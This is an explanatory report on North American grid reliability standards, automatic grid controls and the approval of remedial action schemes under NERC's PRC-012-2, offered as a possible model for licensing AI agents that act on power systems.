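# Grid reliability standards and operator certification as a model for licensing AI agents

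## Who runs the North American grid, and who makes its rules?

Grid reliability standards are binding rules for planning and running North America's bulk power system, which includes the high-voltage network and the large power plants connected to it, but not local distribution lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit body that grew out of the electricity industry, writes and enforces the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them. There are well over a hundred standards, on subjects from tree trimming to the training of control-room staff.

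Some of these rules determine who or what may act on the grid and what evidence is required first, so they are a possible model for licensing AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools without step-by-step human instruction. Suppose a utility tells an agent to keep a transmission line below its limit through a hot afternoon. The agent reads the line's measurements, runs a simulation, decides which power plant should produce less and by how much, and sends that plant the order. A person whose job is to give such orders needs a certificate. What must an agent's owner show, and to whom, before the agent may act on critical infrastructure?

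### Balance, frequency and the N-1 rule

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so power plants must produce it at the moment customers use it. The continent has four separate networks (Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec), and FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide, likens each to one large machine. Within a network the generators turn in step, and the alternating current they produce completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; when the plants produce too much, it rises. Small deviations are normal, but large ones can damage turbines, and if the frequency falls far enough, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system.

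An imbalance affects the whole network at once. If a large generator in Kentucky fails, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators all over the eastern half of the continent raise their output to make up the loss. Much of this happens in a fraction of a second, faster than any operator could react, through devices called governors that sense the speed of each turbine's shaft and adjust the steam or fuel.

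Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, is a more local measure than frequency, so a city can have a serious voltage problem while an operator's screen shows a normal 60 hertz. Voltage drops where an area is short of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment but delivers no net energy. Low voltage can cause further drops until the local system collapses, while high voltage can break down insulation and cause arcs.

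Grid operators must do more than keep supply and demand balanced, because equipment fails without warning. Engineers call the unexpected loss of a line, generator or other element a contingency. Under the N-1 rule, the system must survive any single contingency, meaning that the remaining equipment stays within its emergency limits and the network stays stable, so the first failure does not cause a second. Most of the rulebook exists to prevent cascading, the uncontrolled spread of failures from one element to the next.

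Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts (MW) and can import power over three identical lines, each able to carry 400 MW. Importing all 900 MW would put 300 MW on each line, which is within its limit. The N-1 rule still forbids this, because if one line failed, the other two would have to carry 450 MW each. So the operator must hold imports to 800 MW and run a plant inside the city for the other 100 MW, even if that plant costs more.

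If one line fails, the two remaining lines carry 400 MW each, exactly their limit, and the operators have at most 30 minutes to make the system able to withstand another loss. Since that loss would leave a single line, imports must fall to 400 MW, and the city must find 500 MW locally or cut off customers. Utilities often go beyond N-1 and prepare for two simultaneous losses, for instance where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

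The example also shows that current meter readings are not enough to determine whether an action on the grid is safe. The forbidden state, with 300 MW on each line, looks better on the meters than the state after the failure. It is forbidden because of what the failure would cause, which someone has to calculate in advance.

### Who does what

Many organizations share control of the grid. A transmission operator looks after the lines in its own area and directs the switching on them; FERC counts about 174 in the United States. A balancing authority keeps generation equal to demand within a metered boundary, and there are about 101. A reliability coordinator oversees both. It has the widest view of a region's grid and the authority to direct the other operators in an emergency. The Eastern network has 13 reliability coordinators, the Western network has two, and Texas has one.

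Planning coordinators, called planning authorities in older documents, pull together studies of whether the network will withstand contingencies in the years ahead, given the expected demand and plants. Equipment owners are responsible for the ratings, maintenance and protective device settings of their plants and lines.

When one of the three lines into the imaginary city fails, the transmission operator sees the strain on the other two and calculates how much the flow on them must fall. The balancing authority raises output inside the city and lowers it elsewhere. The reliability coordinator checks that these changes do not overload a neighbour's lines, and can order customers cut off if nothing else works. The owner repairs the line. The planning coordinator is responsible for studying, years in advance, whether the city needs a fourth line. One company often holds several of these roles.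 The people at its control desks, called system operators, each need a personal certificate.

The organisations need approval too. To become a reliability coordinator, balancing authority or transmission operator, an organisation must show that it has the tools, procedures and trained staff to meet every standard for that role. NERC and a regional body judge the application together, normally within nine months, and the approval lapses if the organisation does not start work within a year. The organisation may have to be certified again if it moves its control centre or replaces the central software that monitors and controls power flows.

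### How a rule comes into force

Until the 2000s, compliance with reliability standards was voluntary and rested on peer pressure. A blackout in August 2003 that cut power to about 50 million people prompted Congress to make it mandatory by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005. Section 215 lets FERC certify one "electric reliability organization", which must be independent of the companies that own, run and use the bulk power system but give them a fair voice. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. Canadian provinces keep their own authority over reliability and recognise NERC through separate agreements.

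The law gives the standards a narrow aim, which is to keep a sudden disturbance or an unexpected failure from causing instability, uncontrolled separation of the network or cascading failures. The standards cannot require anyone to build a new transmission line or power plant.

Anyone directly and materially affected by grid reliability can request a standard in writing. If a committee of industry representatives accepts the request after public comment, it appoints a team of technical experts, mostly volunteers from the industry, to write a draft. NERC posts the draft for at least 45 days of comment, and the team revises it. For the draft to pass, at least 75 percent of those who signed up to vote on it must then do so, and two thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour. NERC weights the votes by segment (ten in all, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers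 and regulators) so that a large group cannot win by numbers alone.

A standard can pass without unanimous support. In July 2026, a revised standard on ride-through, the ability of wind, solar and battery plants to stay connected and behave properly during a brief disturbance, passed with 88.12 percent approval. The New York State Reliability Council had voted against it, according to the council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

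NERC's board of trustees can adopt or reject a standard approved by ballot, but it cannot edit the text. FERC cannot edit it either, and must approve the standard or remand it (send it back to NERC). When judging the content, FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. Section 215 also lets FERC initiate a standard by ordering NERC to submit one on a specific matter. First and Faugust (2025), two FERC lawyers, write in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that FERC has used this power often and to great effect.

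A new standard usually takes a year or more. In 2023, FERC ordered new standards for wind, solar and battery plants, and allowed NERC to deliver them in three batches because the work was so large. NERC filed the second batch on November 4, 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Section 321 of NERC's rules lets its board bypass the ballot when the normal process fails to produce what FERC has ordered. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* describes a case in which the board sent FERC a standard that had not won ballot approval. The normal process may also get shorter. In February 2026, the board accepted a task force's proposals for simpler balloting and faster paths for urgent projects. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that NERC was taking comments on the necessary rule changes that May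 and June.

### Audits and penalties

NERC leaves most compliance checks to six regional entities, each responsible for the companies in its part of the continent. They conduct scheduled audits and random spot checks, follow up on complaints, and take companies' reports of their own violations. NERC's procedural rules have long required audits of reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators at least once every three years. Other companies face audits at intervals that depend on the risk they pose.

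FERC set the maximum penalty at $1,584,648 per violation, per day, in January 2025. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed that figure in August 2026 under *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. NERC's own penalty guidelines had a lower ceiling, which First and Faugust give as $1,291,894, unchanged since 2021. A NERC penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, which may review and change it. By law, the amount must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to remedy it.

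Daily maximum penalties are a poor guide to what companies pay in practice. A cascading outage in September 2011 left more than five million people in California, Arizona and Mexico without power for up to 12 hours. The settlements totaled $37.9 million, of which $27.65 million went into improvements beyond what the standards required, including a large battery and extra staff for the reliability coordinator.

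### What falls under the rules, and what escapes

The statute defines the bulk power system loosely, as the facilities and control systems needed to operate an interconnected transmission network, plus the energy from power plants needed to keep that network reliable. NERC's working definition uses voltage and size so that engineers can apply it. Transmission equipment is covered if it operates at 100 kilovolts (kV) or higher. A generator connected at 100 kV or higher is covered if its rating exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical capacity close to the megawatt, and so is a plant whose generators total more than 75 MVA. For a wind or solar farm made of many small units, NERC's *Bulk Electric System Definition Reference Document* (2014) applies the 75 MVA test to the total and then counts each unit within it.

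The 100 kV threshold was not always firm. In June 2007, a lightning strike at or near a substation in Queens, New York, led to the loss of six 138 kV lines and five generators, and 137,000 customers lost power. The lines were well above 100 kV, but NERC let regional bodies adjust its definition at the time, and the Northeast's version had allowed the lines to count as local distribution, which the standards did not cover. In 2010, FERC told NERC to close the gap, and NERC did so by removing the regional discretion and adding a list of inclusions and exclusions that applies everywhere.

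Companies can still ask for an exception, though few have. By mid-2017 NERC had approved six requests to take equipment out of the definition and 36 to bring equipment in. NERC can also register a company that falls below the thresholds if it finds the company material to reliability.

More recently, the thresholds were lowered for plants that feed the grid through inverters, the electronic converters used by wind, solar and battery plants. Many of these plants were individually too small to meet the old thresholds, but a single fault could disconnect many of them at once. The rules now apply to owners and operators of such plants with a capacity of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kV or more. NERC expected this to cover about 97.5 percent of the inverter-based plants on the bulk power system. Its register, which usually listed 1,200 to 1,400 companies, grew to more than 1,800.

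Section 215 excludes Alaska, Hawaii, ordinary retail customers, and local distribution, including the rooftop panels and small batteries connected to it. Large data centres have so far had no standards of their own, although Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, described a draft for computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV and above.

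The register lists companies by the functions they perform, and those functions determine which standards apply to each company. It does not list devices or programs separately. A registered company may hire a contractor for a task such as testing its relays, but the company remains responsible for whether the task meets the standard. By the same logic, a utility that let an AI agent send orders to its plants would be responsible for each order as if one of its own staff had sent it.

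## Which automatic controls may act without asking a human?

A utility is responsible for what its automatic equipment does, but its staff do not have to approve each action beforehand. The table lists the main kinds of automatic control on the grid, roughly from fastest to slowest. The speeds are typical and vary between installations.

| Control | What it measures | What it may do | Typical speed |
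|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Current and voltage at one piece of equipment | Open circuit breakers to disconnect equipment | Under a tenth of a second for a short circuit on a major line |
| Voltage regulator | Voltage at a generator's terminals | Change the generator's magnetic field, and so its voltage and reactive power | A fraction of a second |
| Governor | Speed of a turbine's shaft | Raise or lower the generator's power | Starts within seconds |
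| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency at a substation | Disconnect a preset block of customers | About a quarter of a second after the frequency crosses the setting |
| Remedial action scheme | A specific condition, such as the loss of a particular line | Carry out a preset response, such as tripping a power plant | A fraction of a second to minutes |
| Automatic generation control | Frequency, and power crossing the area's boundary | Signal plants to raise or lower output | New signals every few seconds, full effect in minutes |
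| Market dispatch | Demand, plants' price offers and line limits | Set a target output for each plant | About every five minutes |

### Who sets the controls and who checks them

The company that owns a line or generator chooses the settings of its protective relays, within limits set by NERC's standards. Several of those limits are meant to keep relays from disconnecting healthy equipment. A heavily loaded line can carry enough current to resemble a line with a short circuit, so FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved specific criteria for setting relays that respond to load. Power can also surge back and forth between generators after a disturbance and then settle without help. FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard* (2016) approved a rule requiring relays to distinguish these stable swings from faults.

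Owners must also coordinate their relays so that the relays operate in the intended order during a fault, as NERC explained when it proposed that rule. After a protection system operates, its owner must determine whether it worked as designed. The *PRC-004-5 Standard Application Guide* from MRO, the regional entity for the Midwest, explains how to determine this and how to plan the repair if the system did not work as designed.

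Generator owners set the voltage regulators and governors. The National Law Review lists other standards that cover verifying the computer models of both controls. The models are verified because planners' studies depend on their accuracy.

A governor has two important settings. The deadband is the range of small frequency deviations that it does not respond to. The droop is the change in frequency, as a percentage of 60 hertz, that would move the plant from zero to full output. With a droop of 5 percent, that change is 3 hertz, so a fall of 0.1 hertz beyond the deadband raises output by about 3 percent of the plant's capacity.

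Texas has binding rules for both settings. Under Texas RE's *Primary Frequency Response in the ERCOT Region*, a plant's initial score compares its actual response with the expected one between 20 and 52 seconds after a frequency event starts. Each month, the balancing authority calculates a 12-month rolling average of each plant's scores and sends it to the enforcement authority, according to Texas RE's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*. A badly tuned governor therefore shows up in the scores even if it never contributes to a blackout. NERC's *Primary Frequency Control*, a non-binding guideline, recommends settings for plants beyond Texas.

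Governors can stop a fall in frequency, but they do not bring it back to exactly 60 hertz. Automatic generation control, which is software in the balancing authority's control room, does that. It calculates the area control error, which is roughly the difference between the area's actual and scheduled power exchange with its neighbours, adjusted for the area's share of correcting the frequency. It then signals plants to raise or lower output.

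NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) uses "primary control" for the local response of governors and motors, and "secondary control" for correction by a central system. NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* requires balancing authorities to collect the data used to calculate area control error at least every six seconds. If a balancing authority cannot calculate this error for a prolonged period, it must tell its reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of when the problem began.

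Market dispatch is the slowest of these controls and makes the most complicated choices. The market operator's software finds the cheapest combination of plant outputs that meets demand and stays within the N-1 limits. Engineers specify the objective and the limits in advance, but they don't choose the outputs. Control-room staff can override the result. Where there is no organised market, a utility does a similar calculation for its own plants. The rules for most US markets are in tariffs that FERC approves.

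### Why an operator would be too late

Suppose a network suddenly loses a tenth of its generation. Customers go on drawing the same power, and for the first moments the missing energy comes from the spinning rotors of the remaining generators, which slow down. Engineers describe this store of energy by the inertia constant, H. If H is 4 seconds, the rotors hold as much energy as the generators would produce in four seconds at their full rating. The frequency starts to change at the rate

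df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the imbalance as a share of the generators' rating. The 2 is there because kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so a 1 percent drop in speed releases about 2 percent of the energy. With f₀ = 60 hertz, a shortfall of 10 percent and H = 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 60 × 0.10 / 8 = 0.75 hertz per second. It reaches 59.5 hertz in about 0.67 seconds.

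By then the rotors have lost less than 2 percent of their energy, but the network's equipment can tolerate only a narrow range of frequencies. An operator who has to notice an alarm, find the cause and telephone a power plant needs minutes.

The formula gives only the initial slope. Within seconds, governors add power and some customers' equipment draws less, as FERC noted in an inquiry, so the frequency usually falls less steeply from then on. The formula also treats the network as one machine, although frequency differs from place to place just after a disturbance. It assumes that H is constant and that no more plants disconnect. Further disconnections would make the fall steeper.

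A sudden 10 percent loss would be extraordinary for a network as large as the Eastern one. It is more plausible in an island, a part of the network that has broken away from the rest and must balance supply and demand alone. That is why planners design load shedding around islands.

### How under-frequency load shedding works

NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (PRC-006) describes this control as a last resort and makes the planning coordinator responsible for its design. Considering past events and studies, the coordinator first writes criteria for where the network might split into islands, then uses them to identify the islands. These must include any part of the network that an existing scheme would detach on purpose, and one large island that covers the whole region or interconnection.

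The coordinator then has to show by simulation that its plan can handle an imbalance of up to 25 percent in each island. The standard defines the imbalance as demand minus actual generation, divided by demand, so an island with 10,000 MW of demand and 7,500 MW of generation is at the limit. In the simulation:

- The frequency must stay above a floor, which is 58 hertz for the first two seconds, then rises along a curve, and is 59.3 hertz after a minute.
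- The frequency must stay below a ceiling, which is 61.8 hertz for the first four seconds and comes down to 60.7 hertz after 30 seconds. A plan that disconnects too many customers would fail this check, because the island would then have too much generation.
- The ratio of voltage to frequency at the larger generators must not exceed 118 percent of normal for more than two seconds in total, or 110 percent for more than 45 seconds. A high ratio overheats the iron cores of generators and transformers.

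The two frequency checks can end before a minute is up if the frequency settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz.

The continent-wide standard specifies these results and leaves the number and size of the stages to the designers. *UFLS PRC-006-5 D.B.3.1 Corrective Action Plan* (2025), from WECC, the regional entity for the Western network, gives the stages of two western plans. In WECC's plan, relays disconnect 5.3 percent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.1 hertz. Four more blocks of 5.9 to 6.7 percent follow at 58.9, 58.7, 58.5 and 58.3 hertz, for a total of 31.1 percent. The other plan starts earlier, at 59.3 hertz, and has five equal blocks totaling 28 percent. Both plans reserve a further 6 percent of demand for cases where the frequency stops falling but does not recover.

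Stages prevent the plan from cutting off more customers than a small shortfall requires, but they are less precise in a large one. WECC's plan gives a relay and its circuit breaker 14 cycles, or 0.233 seconds, to disconnect a block. With a 25 percent imbalance and the same four seconds of stored energy as before, the frequency would fall by 1.875 hertz per second, or 0.44 hertz in 14 cycles. When the first block of customers lost power, the frequency would be about 58.66 hertz, already below the triggers for the second and third blocks. The simple formula leaves out details that would determine whether the frequency then stayed above 58 hertz, so the standard requires a dynamic simulation, which calculates the behaviour of the generators and relays moment by moment.

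Transmission owners and local distribution companies install the relays and must follow the plan. They can comment in writing before the coordinator makes it final, and the coordinator must reply. So by the time an emergency happens, planners and utilities have already chosen, sometimes years earlier, which customers will lose power.

The coordinator must repeat the design assessment at least every five years. The simulation must include generators whose protection would disconnect them early, since their loss would worsen the shortfall. If an island forms and the frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, the coordinator has one year to assess how well the equipment and the plan worked. If it finds deficiencies, it must reassess the design within two years of the event.

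These checks find problems, but fixing them can take years. In late 2024, WECC's working group identified a simulation in which the frequency of a northern island fell below the 58-hertz floor. It then found similar failures in its 2019 and 2021 assessments. In the latest model, only 25.6 percent of the island's demand was connected to load-shedding relays, less than either plan required. WECC suspected that the shortfall was seasonal. Planners check their coverage at their own system's peak, which in the north is generally in winter, but the simulation represented a summer day.

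No blackout had exposed the shortfall, and part of it may have come from errors in the model rather than from the grid itself. WECC therefore planned to correct the model before asking utilities to install more relays. It also found that the continent-wide version of PRC-006 required a corrective plan after a failed simulation, but the western version did not. The last date in its timetable for new relays was September 2026. WECC noted that by then seven and a half years would have passed since its last valid report. Western voters approved changes to their version of the standard in April 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Notice of WECC-0157 Ballot Results*).

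### What counts as a remedial action scheme

Under-frequency load shedding is similar enough from place to place for one standard to cover it. Other automatic controls address problems specific to one part of the network. Suppose a power plant sends its output to a city over two lines, and neither line can carry all of it. If one line fails, the plant must cut its output at once. The owner can install a scheme that monitors both lines and trips a generator when either one opens.

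NERC's *Remedial Action Scheme Definition Development* (2014) defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects predetermined conditions on the system and automatically takes corrective action. It may adjust or trip generation, trip load or reconfigure the network, among other actions. Its purpose may be to meet a NERC standard, keep the system stable, keep voltages or power flows acceptable, or limit the effects of cascading or another extreme event. Older documents also use the term "special protection system", which has had the same official definition since April 1, 2017 (FERC, 2017).

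NERC chose broad wording because a narrow definition could have missed schemes that needed review, as FERC's *Revisions to Emergency Operations Reliability Standards* (2015) recounts. Taken alone, the wording would cover a great deal of ordinary equipment, so NERC added a list of 14 things that do not individually count:

- protection that detects a fault and isolates the faulty equipment
- under-frequency and undervoltage load shedding that consists only of distributed relays
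- relays that separate generators which have lost step with the network, or that block tripping during a power swing
- automatic reclosing of a circuit after a fault
- schemes that switch off one piece of equipment to save it from damage, for example when a transformer overheats
- controllers that adjust voltage or power-flow devices at their own station, using only measurements from that station
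- controllers that switch simple voltage equipment at other stations to keep one fast electronic voltage device within its working range
- remote switching of voltage equipment that an operator would otherwise do by hand
- schemes that de-energise a line when one end is open
- protection for customers stranded in an island with a generator that may be unable to hold frequency and voltage
- automatic sequences that only a system operator can start
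- controls that damp oscillations by adjusting direct-current links or fast electronic devices
- protection that directly detects sub-synchronous resonance, an oscillation below 60 hertz that can damage turbine shafts
- ordinary generator controls, including governors, voltage regulators and automatic generation control

The exclusions apply to controls "individually," so an excluded control can still be part of a remedial action scheme. Automatic reclosing is exempt on its own, for instance, but a scheme that recloses a line and also cuts generation to prevent instability is a remedial action scheme.

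Exempt controls must still follow general rules, such as those for relays and load shedding. A remedial action scheme needs individual approval from the reliability coordinator before it goes into service. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), the standard for that approval, explains that these schemes are "unique and customized" and can create risks that their owners do not see.

Some borderline cases show how NERC separates exempt controls from those that need approval. A relay that disconnects an overloaded transformer to protect it is exempt, but a scheme that disconnects other equipment to relieve the transformer is not. Protection that measures a harmful resonance directly is exempt, but a scheme needs approval if it trips a generator because the network has entered a configuration that studies have linked to resonance. In these cases, the exempt control measures the problem directly or acts only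 on the equipment at risk, while the custom scheme relies on someone's analysis of how the wider network will behave, which a reviewer has to check.

This does not explain every exclusion. Automatic generation control sends signals to plants across a wide area, yet it is exempt as a traditional generator control. In explaining 12 of the 14 exclusions, NERC states that the drafting team accepted them as consistent with industry practice. The exclusions were therefore based in large part on familiarity. That is reasonable for governors, because engineers have a century of experience with them, but it does not help classify a new kind of control.

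The drafting team considered and rejected using studies to decide which schemes should count, because it expected the screening to take a lot of work and to depend on assumptions that would vary from company to company. A definition with a fixed list is quicker and more consistent, but a control's legal category may not match the harm it could do.

### Four conditions, and a control that fits them badly

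NERC's rules suggest that a control may act alone when someone has specified the trigger in advance, the action has limits, a person could not act in time, and engineers know what would happen if the control acted by mistake. NERC has no general test, however.

Speed is the least essential condition for letting a control act without asking a human. Relays and load shedding work without an operator because they must act faster than a person could, but people could do some of the work of automatic generation control by hand, and market dispatch leaves minutes between decisions. The latter two save labour and handle calculations too large for a person, and operators can intervene when the results look wrong.

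A trigger specified in advance is more common, but market dispatch fits that condition only loosely too. Its software runs on a schedule and selects a combination of outputs that no one has listed beforehand. This is acceptable because the limits are explicit: each plant has a range of possible outputs, and the software must stay within the N-1 limits on the lines. Dispatch is probably the closest existing control to an AI agent that selects its own actions within an operating envelope, meaning the stated conditions, actions and limits within which it may act.

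The rules treat mistaken automatic actions differently depending on the control. If one relay wrongly disconnects one line, the N-1 rule already covers the result. A remedial action scheme can do several things at once, so NERC requires a study of what happens if it acts when it should not. NERC notes that the worst case is often the one in which every programmed action occurs. Quebec also requires its planners to test their load-shedding plan against a remedial action scheme that operates for the wrong event.

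Undervoltage load shedding is a harder case because its category depends on how it is controlled. The distributed form, in which each relay measures the voltage near it and disconnects customers if the voltage stays too low, is exempt. The centrally controlled form, in which a computer collects measurements from several places and orders the disconnections, is a remedial action scheme. Both forms nevertheless have a predetermined trigger and a bounded action, and both can act faster than an operator.

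NERC's only stated reason is that central control resembles remedial action schemes in its design and characteristics. The likely difference is that a faulty local relay cuts off one block of customers, whereas a faulty central computer could cut off all of them, or fail to cut off any when all need to be disconnected. NERC asked FERC to approve the definitions of both forms at the same time so that central schemes would not fall into a gap between them.

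The category alone does not determine how dangerous a particular scheme is. *PRC-012-2* says that centrally controlled undervoltage load shedding may qualify as limited impact if it protects only a contained area. A limited-impact scheme cannot cause or contribute to cascading or instability, whether it misfires or fails to act. The exemption for distributed relays makes most sense if they fail independently, but they would not fail independently if a planner gave all of them the same wrong setting.

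The definition also applies to software. NERC's drafting team wrote that the hardware or platform makes no difference. If a function in a control room's central software detects predetermined conditions and takes corrective action, that function is part of a remedial action scheme, but the rest of the software is not. A utility could not avoid review by running the same function on an AI model.

An AI agent that decided for itself when to act and what to do would have no predetermined conditions to show a reviewer, so it might fall outside the definition. The exclusion for sequences that an operator starts would also fit poorly. NERC justified that exclusion by saying that the operator chooses a specific sequence and can carry out the steps by hand if the automation fails. An operator who gives an agent a goal has not chosen the steps and may not know what they are.

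## What must be shown before a new automatic emergency scheme is switched on?

A reliability coordinator follows NERC standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, when deciding whether to approve a remedial action scheme, the custom-built kind of automatic control. The standard took effect in the United States on January 1, 2021.

Suppose the power plant in the earlier example, which supplies a city over two lines, has three 300 MW units, and each line can carry 600 MW. At full output each line carries 450 MW. If one line opens, the other would have to carry all 900 MW, which is 300 MW over its limit. Without a scheme, the N-1 rule would therefore limit the plant to 600 MW at all times. The owner proposes a scheme that trips one unit as soon as either line opens, leaving 600 MW on the other. The scheme lets the plant sell up to 300 MW more whenever both lines are working, and it costs far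 less than a third line. NERC acknowledges that companies install schemes for economic advantage as well as for reliability, which is one reason to have somebody else check them.

### The owner's file and the review

The owner starts by sending the reliability coordinator a file, whose contents Attachment 1 of the standard lists. For this plant, the file would include:

- maps and drawings showing the plant, the lines and every site where the scheme measures, decides or acts
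- the condition that arms the scheme, or makes it ready to act (plant output above 600 MW), the event that triggers it (either line opening) and the action (tripping one unit)
- a summary of the studies behind the design, with their dates and the network conditions they assumed
- any planned changes to the network that would affect the scheme
- the sensors, power supplies, communication channels, logic and settings
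- evidence of what happens if the scheme misfires or one of its components fails
- the procedure for testing it

If a device in the scheme also does other jobs, the owner must show that those jobs do not make the scheme less reliable. In its guidance, NERC asks how engineers will isolate the scheme during maintenance and handle upgrades to the device's built-in software. It also advises against using the public telephone network for the scheme's signals.

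The reliability coordinator has four full calendar months to review the file and reply in writing, unless the two sides agree on another schedule. Attachment 2 contains a checklist for the review, but the coordinator can ask about anything else that affects reliability. NERC recommends a panel of specialists in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. Outside experts may help but have no vote.

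The owner must then resolve every problem the coordinator has identified. If they disagree about the remedy, the coordinator decides. If the scheme crosses into another coordinator's area, both coordinators must approve it. This stage has no deadline. NERC reasons that the owner wants the scheme running and the coordinator knows the risk to the grid without it, so neither has much reason to delay.

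An owner also needs approval to retire a scheme. The owner submits a shorter file but must justify the decision, because the network still has to withstand the failures the scheme was built for.

### Why the reliability coordinator is the judge

NERC gives two reasons for making the reliability coordinator the reviewer. The coordinator can see neighbouring areas as well as its own, so it is well placed to notice that two schemes might interfere with each other. It is also less likely than the owner or the local planners to have a stake in the scheme. Planners often have business relationships with the owner and may have helped design the scheme.

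Reliability coordinators have a wide view of the grid, but they mostly deal with the present and the next few days, and NERC says they are less likely to know about long-range plans. So the owner has to describe planned network changes, and the planning coordinator, which already runs the necessary simulations, does the later re-evaluations.

### Misfires, failures to act and clashes

Engineers divide a scheme's reliability into dependability, the certainty that it will act when needed, and security, the certainty that it will not act when it shouldn't. Improving one can easily harm the other. The standard requires both to be tested.

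The security test covers inadvertent operation, when a scheme acts even though the conditions that should trigger it are absent. If any single component could cause this by malfunctioning, the owner must show that the network would remain stable, that failures would not cascade, and that equipment loadings and voltages would stay within their limits.

Suppose a faulty sensor reports that one of the plant's lines has opened, and the scheme trips a 300 MW unit although both lines are working. Each line then carries 300 MW, so neither is overloaded, and the network has lost one generating unit, which the N-1 rule already requires it to survive. But the owner must also look for worse malfunctions. If one logic device can send trip signals to all three units, a fault in that device could remove 900 MW at once, and the network may not survive that even if it can survive losing one unit.

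The dependability test assumes that a line really has opened and that one component of the scheme fails at that moment. The network must still meet the performance requirements for losing that line. With a single sensor, logic device and trip circuit, the plant's scheme would fail this test, because the failure of any one of them would stop it from tripping a unit. The surviving line would then carry 900 MW. If that line sagged into a tree or its relays disconnected it, the city would lose the whole plant.

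The standard allows several remedies:

- **Redundancy.** The owner duplicates the sensors, communication channels, power supplies, logic and trip circuits.
- **Over-tripping.** The scheme sends trip signals to two units instead of one. If one trip circuit fails, the other still removes the necessary 300 MW. The drawback is that when everything works, the city loses 600 MW. A shared logic device could also still disable both circuits.
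- **Automatic backup.** A different automatic action takes over if the first fails.
- **Manual backup.** An operator reduces the plant's output by hand. This is acceptable only if the line can tolerate the overload for long enough, for example if it has an emergency rating of 900 MW for 15 minutes.

Redundancy can improve or reduce security, depending on how the equipment is arranged. Suppose, using invented rates, that one complete set of equipment fails to act once in every 100 times it is needed and misfires once in 50 years. If the owner installs two sets and lets either trip the unit, both will fail together only once in 10,000 times, but one will misfire about every 25 years. If both sets must agree before the unit trips, misfires almost disappear, but the scheme fails to act about once in 50 times.

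With three sets, any two of which must agree, the scheme fails to act about three times in 10,000, and no single faulty set can cause a misfire. NERC accepts such voting as protection against inadvertent operation. As with load-shedding relays, though, a wrong setting shared by all three sets would defeat this protection.

An earlier version of the standard required the network to withstand an inadvertent operation of the scheme, whatever the cause. The current version covers only inadvertent operations that a single component's malfunction can cause. This rewards owners for adding safeguards such as voting, but it also lets an ordinary scheme pass even if an inadvertent operation would be disastrous, as long as no single component could cause it.

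The owner must also show that the scheme will not interact badly with other schemes or with protection and control systems. Suppose a neighbouring utility has a scheme that trips a 500 MW plant when the same line opens. The network might tolerate either loss alone, but one lightning strike would cause both. NERC gives the example of a scheme that reconfigures the network, which changes how much current flows during a short circuit. Relays set for the old current may then no longer work properly.

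An owner needs to know which other schemes exist to check for clashes with them, so each reliability coordinator keeps a register of the schemes in its area and updates it at least once a year. The register lists each scheme's owner, contact details, purpose, triggering conditions and actions, and the dates of its last approval and evaluation. It need not include detailed settings, but a neighbouring company can use the contact details to ask for them.

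### When is a scheme "limited impact"?

The two single-component tests do not apply to a scheme that the coordinator designates as limited impact. The owner must show that neither a misfire nor a failure to act could lead to cascading or instability. NERC exempts these schemes because designing them to survive component failures would complicate them with little benefit to the wider grid.

The 900 MW plant's scheme might qualify for the designation, since NERC gives a scheme that trips generation to relieve an overloaded line as an example of one that could. The owner would have to study both kinds of error. A misfire would disconnect 300 MW of generation. A failure to act could overload the surviving line and eventually disconnect the whole plant, so the owner would need to show that suddenly losing 900 MW would do no harm outside a defined local area. The overload alone would not rule out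 the designation, even if it exceeded the line's rating.

The case depends on more than the plant's size. It would be fairly good if the two lines carried only this plant's power and the city had strong connections to other sources. It would be much weaker if the lines also carried power across the region, because losing both would push that power onto neighbouring lines.

Two regions had their own categories before the continent-wide standard, and NERC accepted schemes from both as limited impact at the outset. In the West, a "local area protection scheme" was one whose failure to operate would not cause the loss of 1,000 MW or more of generation or 300 MW or more of customer demand, or violate the region's performance criteria. This definition covered only failure to operate, while the Northeast's equivalent also covered misoperation. A western scheme could therefore be accepted as limited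 impact even if nobody had studied the effects of it operating at the wrong time.

The planning coordinator must check at least every five years that this status still applies. The first checks of existing schemes were due within five full calendar years of the standard taking effect.

### Which changes need a new approval?

The owner of an approved scheme must go through the review again before making a functional modification. This is a change to the conditions or contingencies the scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its logic (except to correct an existing error), its hardware (except for a like-for-like replacement) or its level of redundancy. The coordinator reviews only the change, but the owner must also summarise what the scheme already does.

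In one of NERC's examples, a scheme arms itself when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW, and a new study shows that the level should be 450 MW. Changing the number is not a functional modification if nothing else changes. In another example, raising the trigger of a load-shedding scheme from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes is not a functional modification either.

Replacing an electromechanical relay with a microprocessor relay doesn't count either, if the new relay performs only the same functions. If the owner uses the new relay to add logic, the change needs approval.

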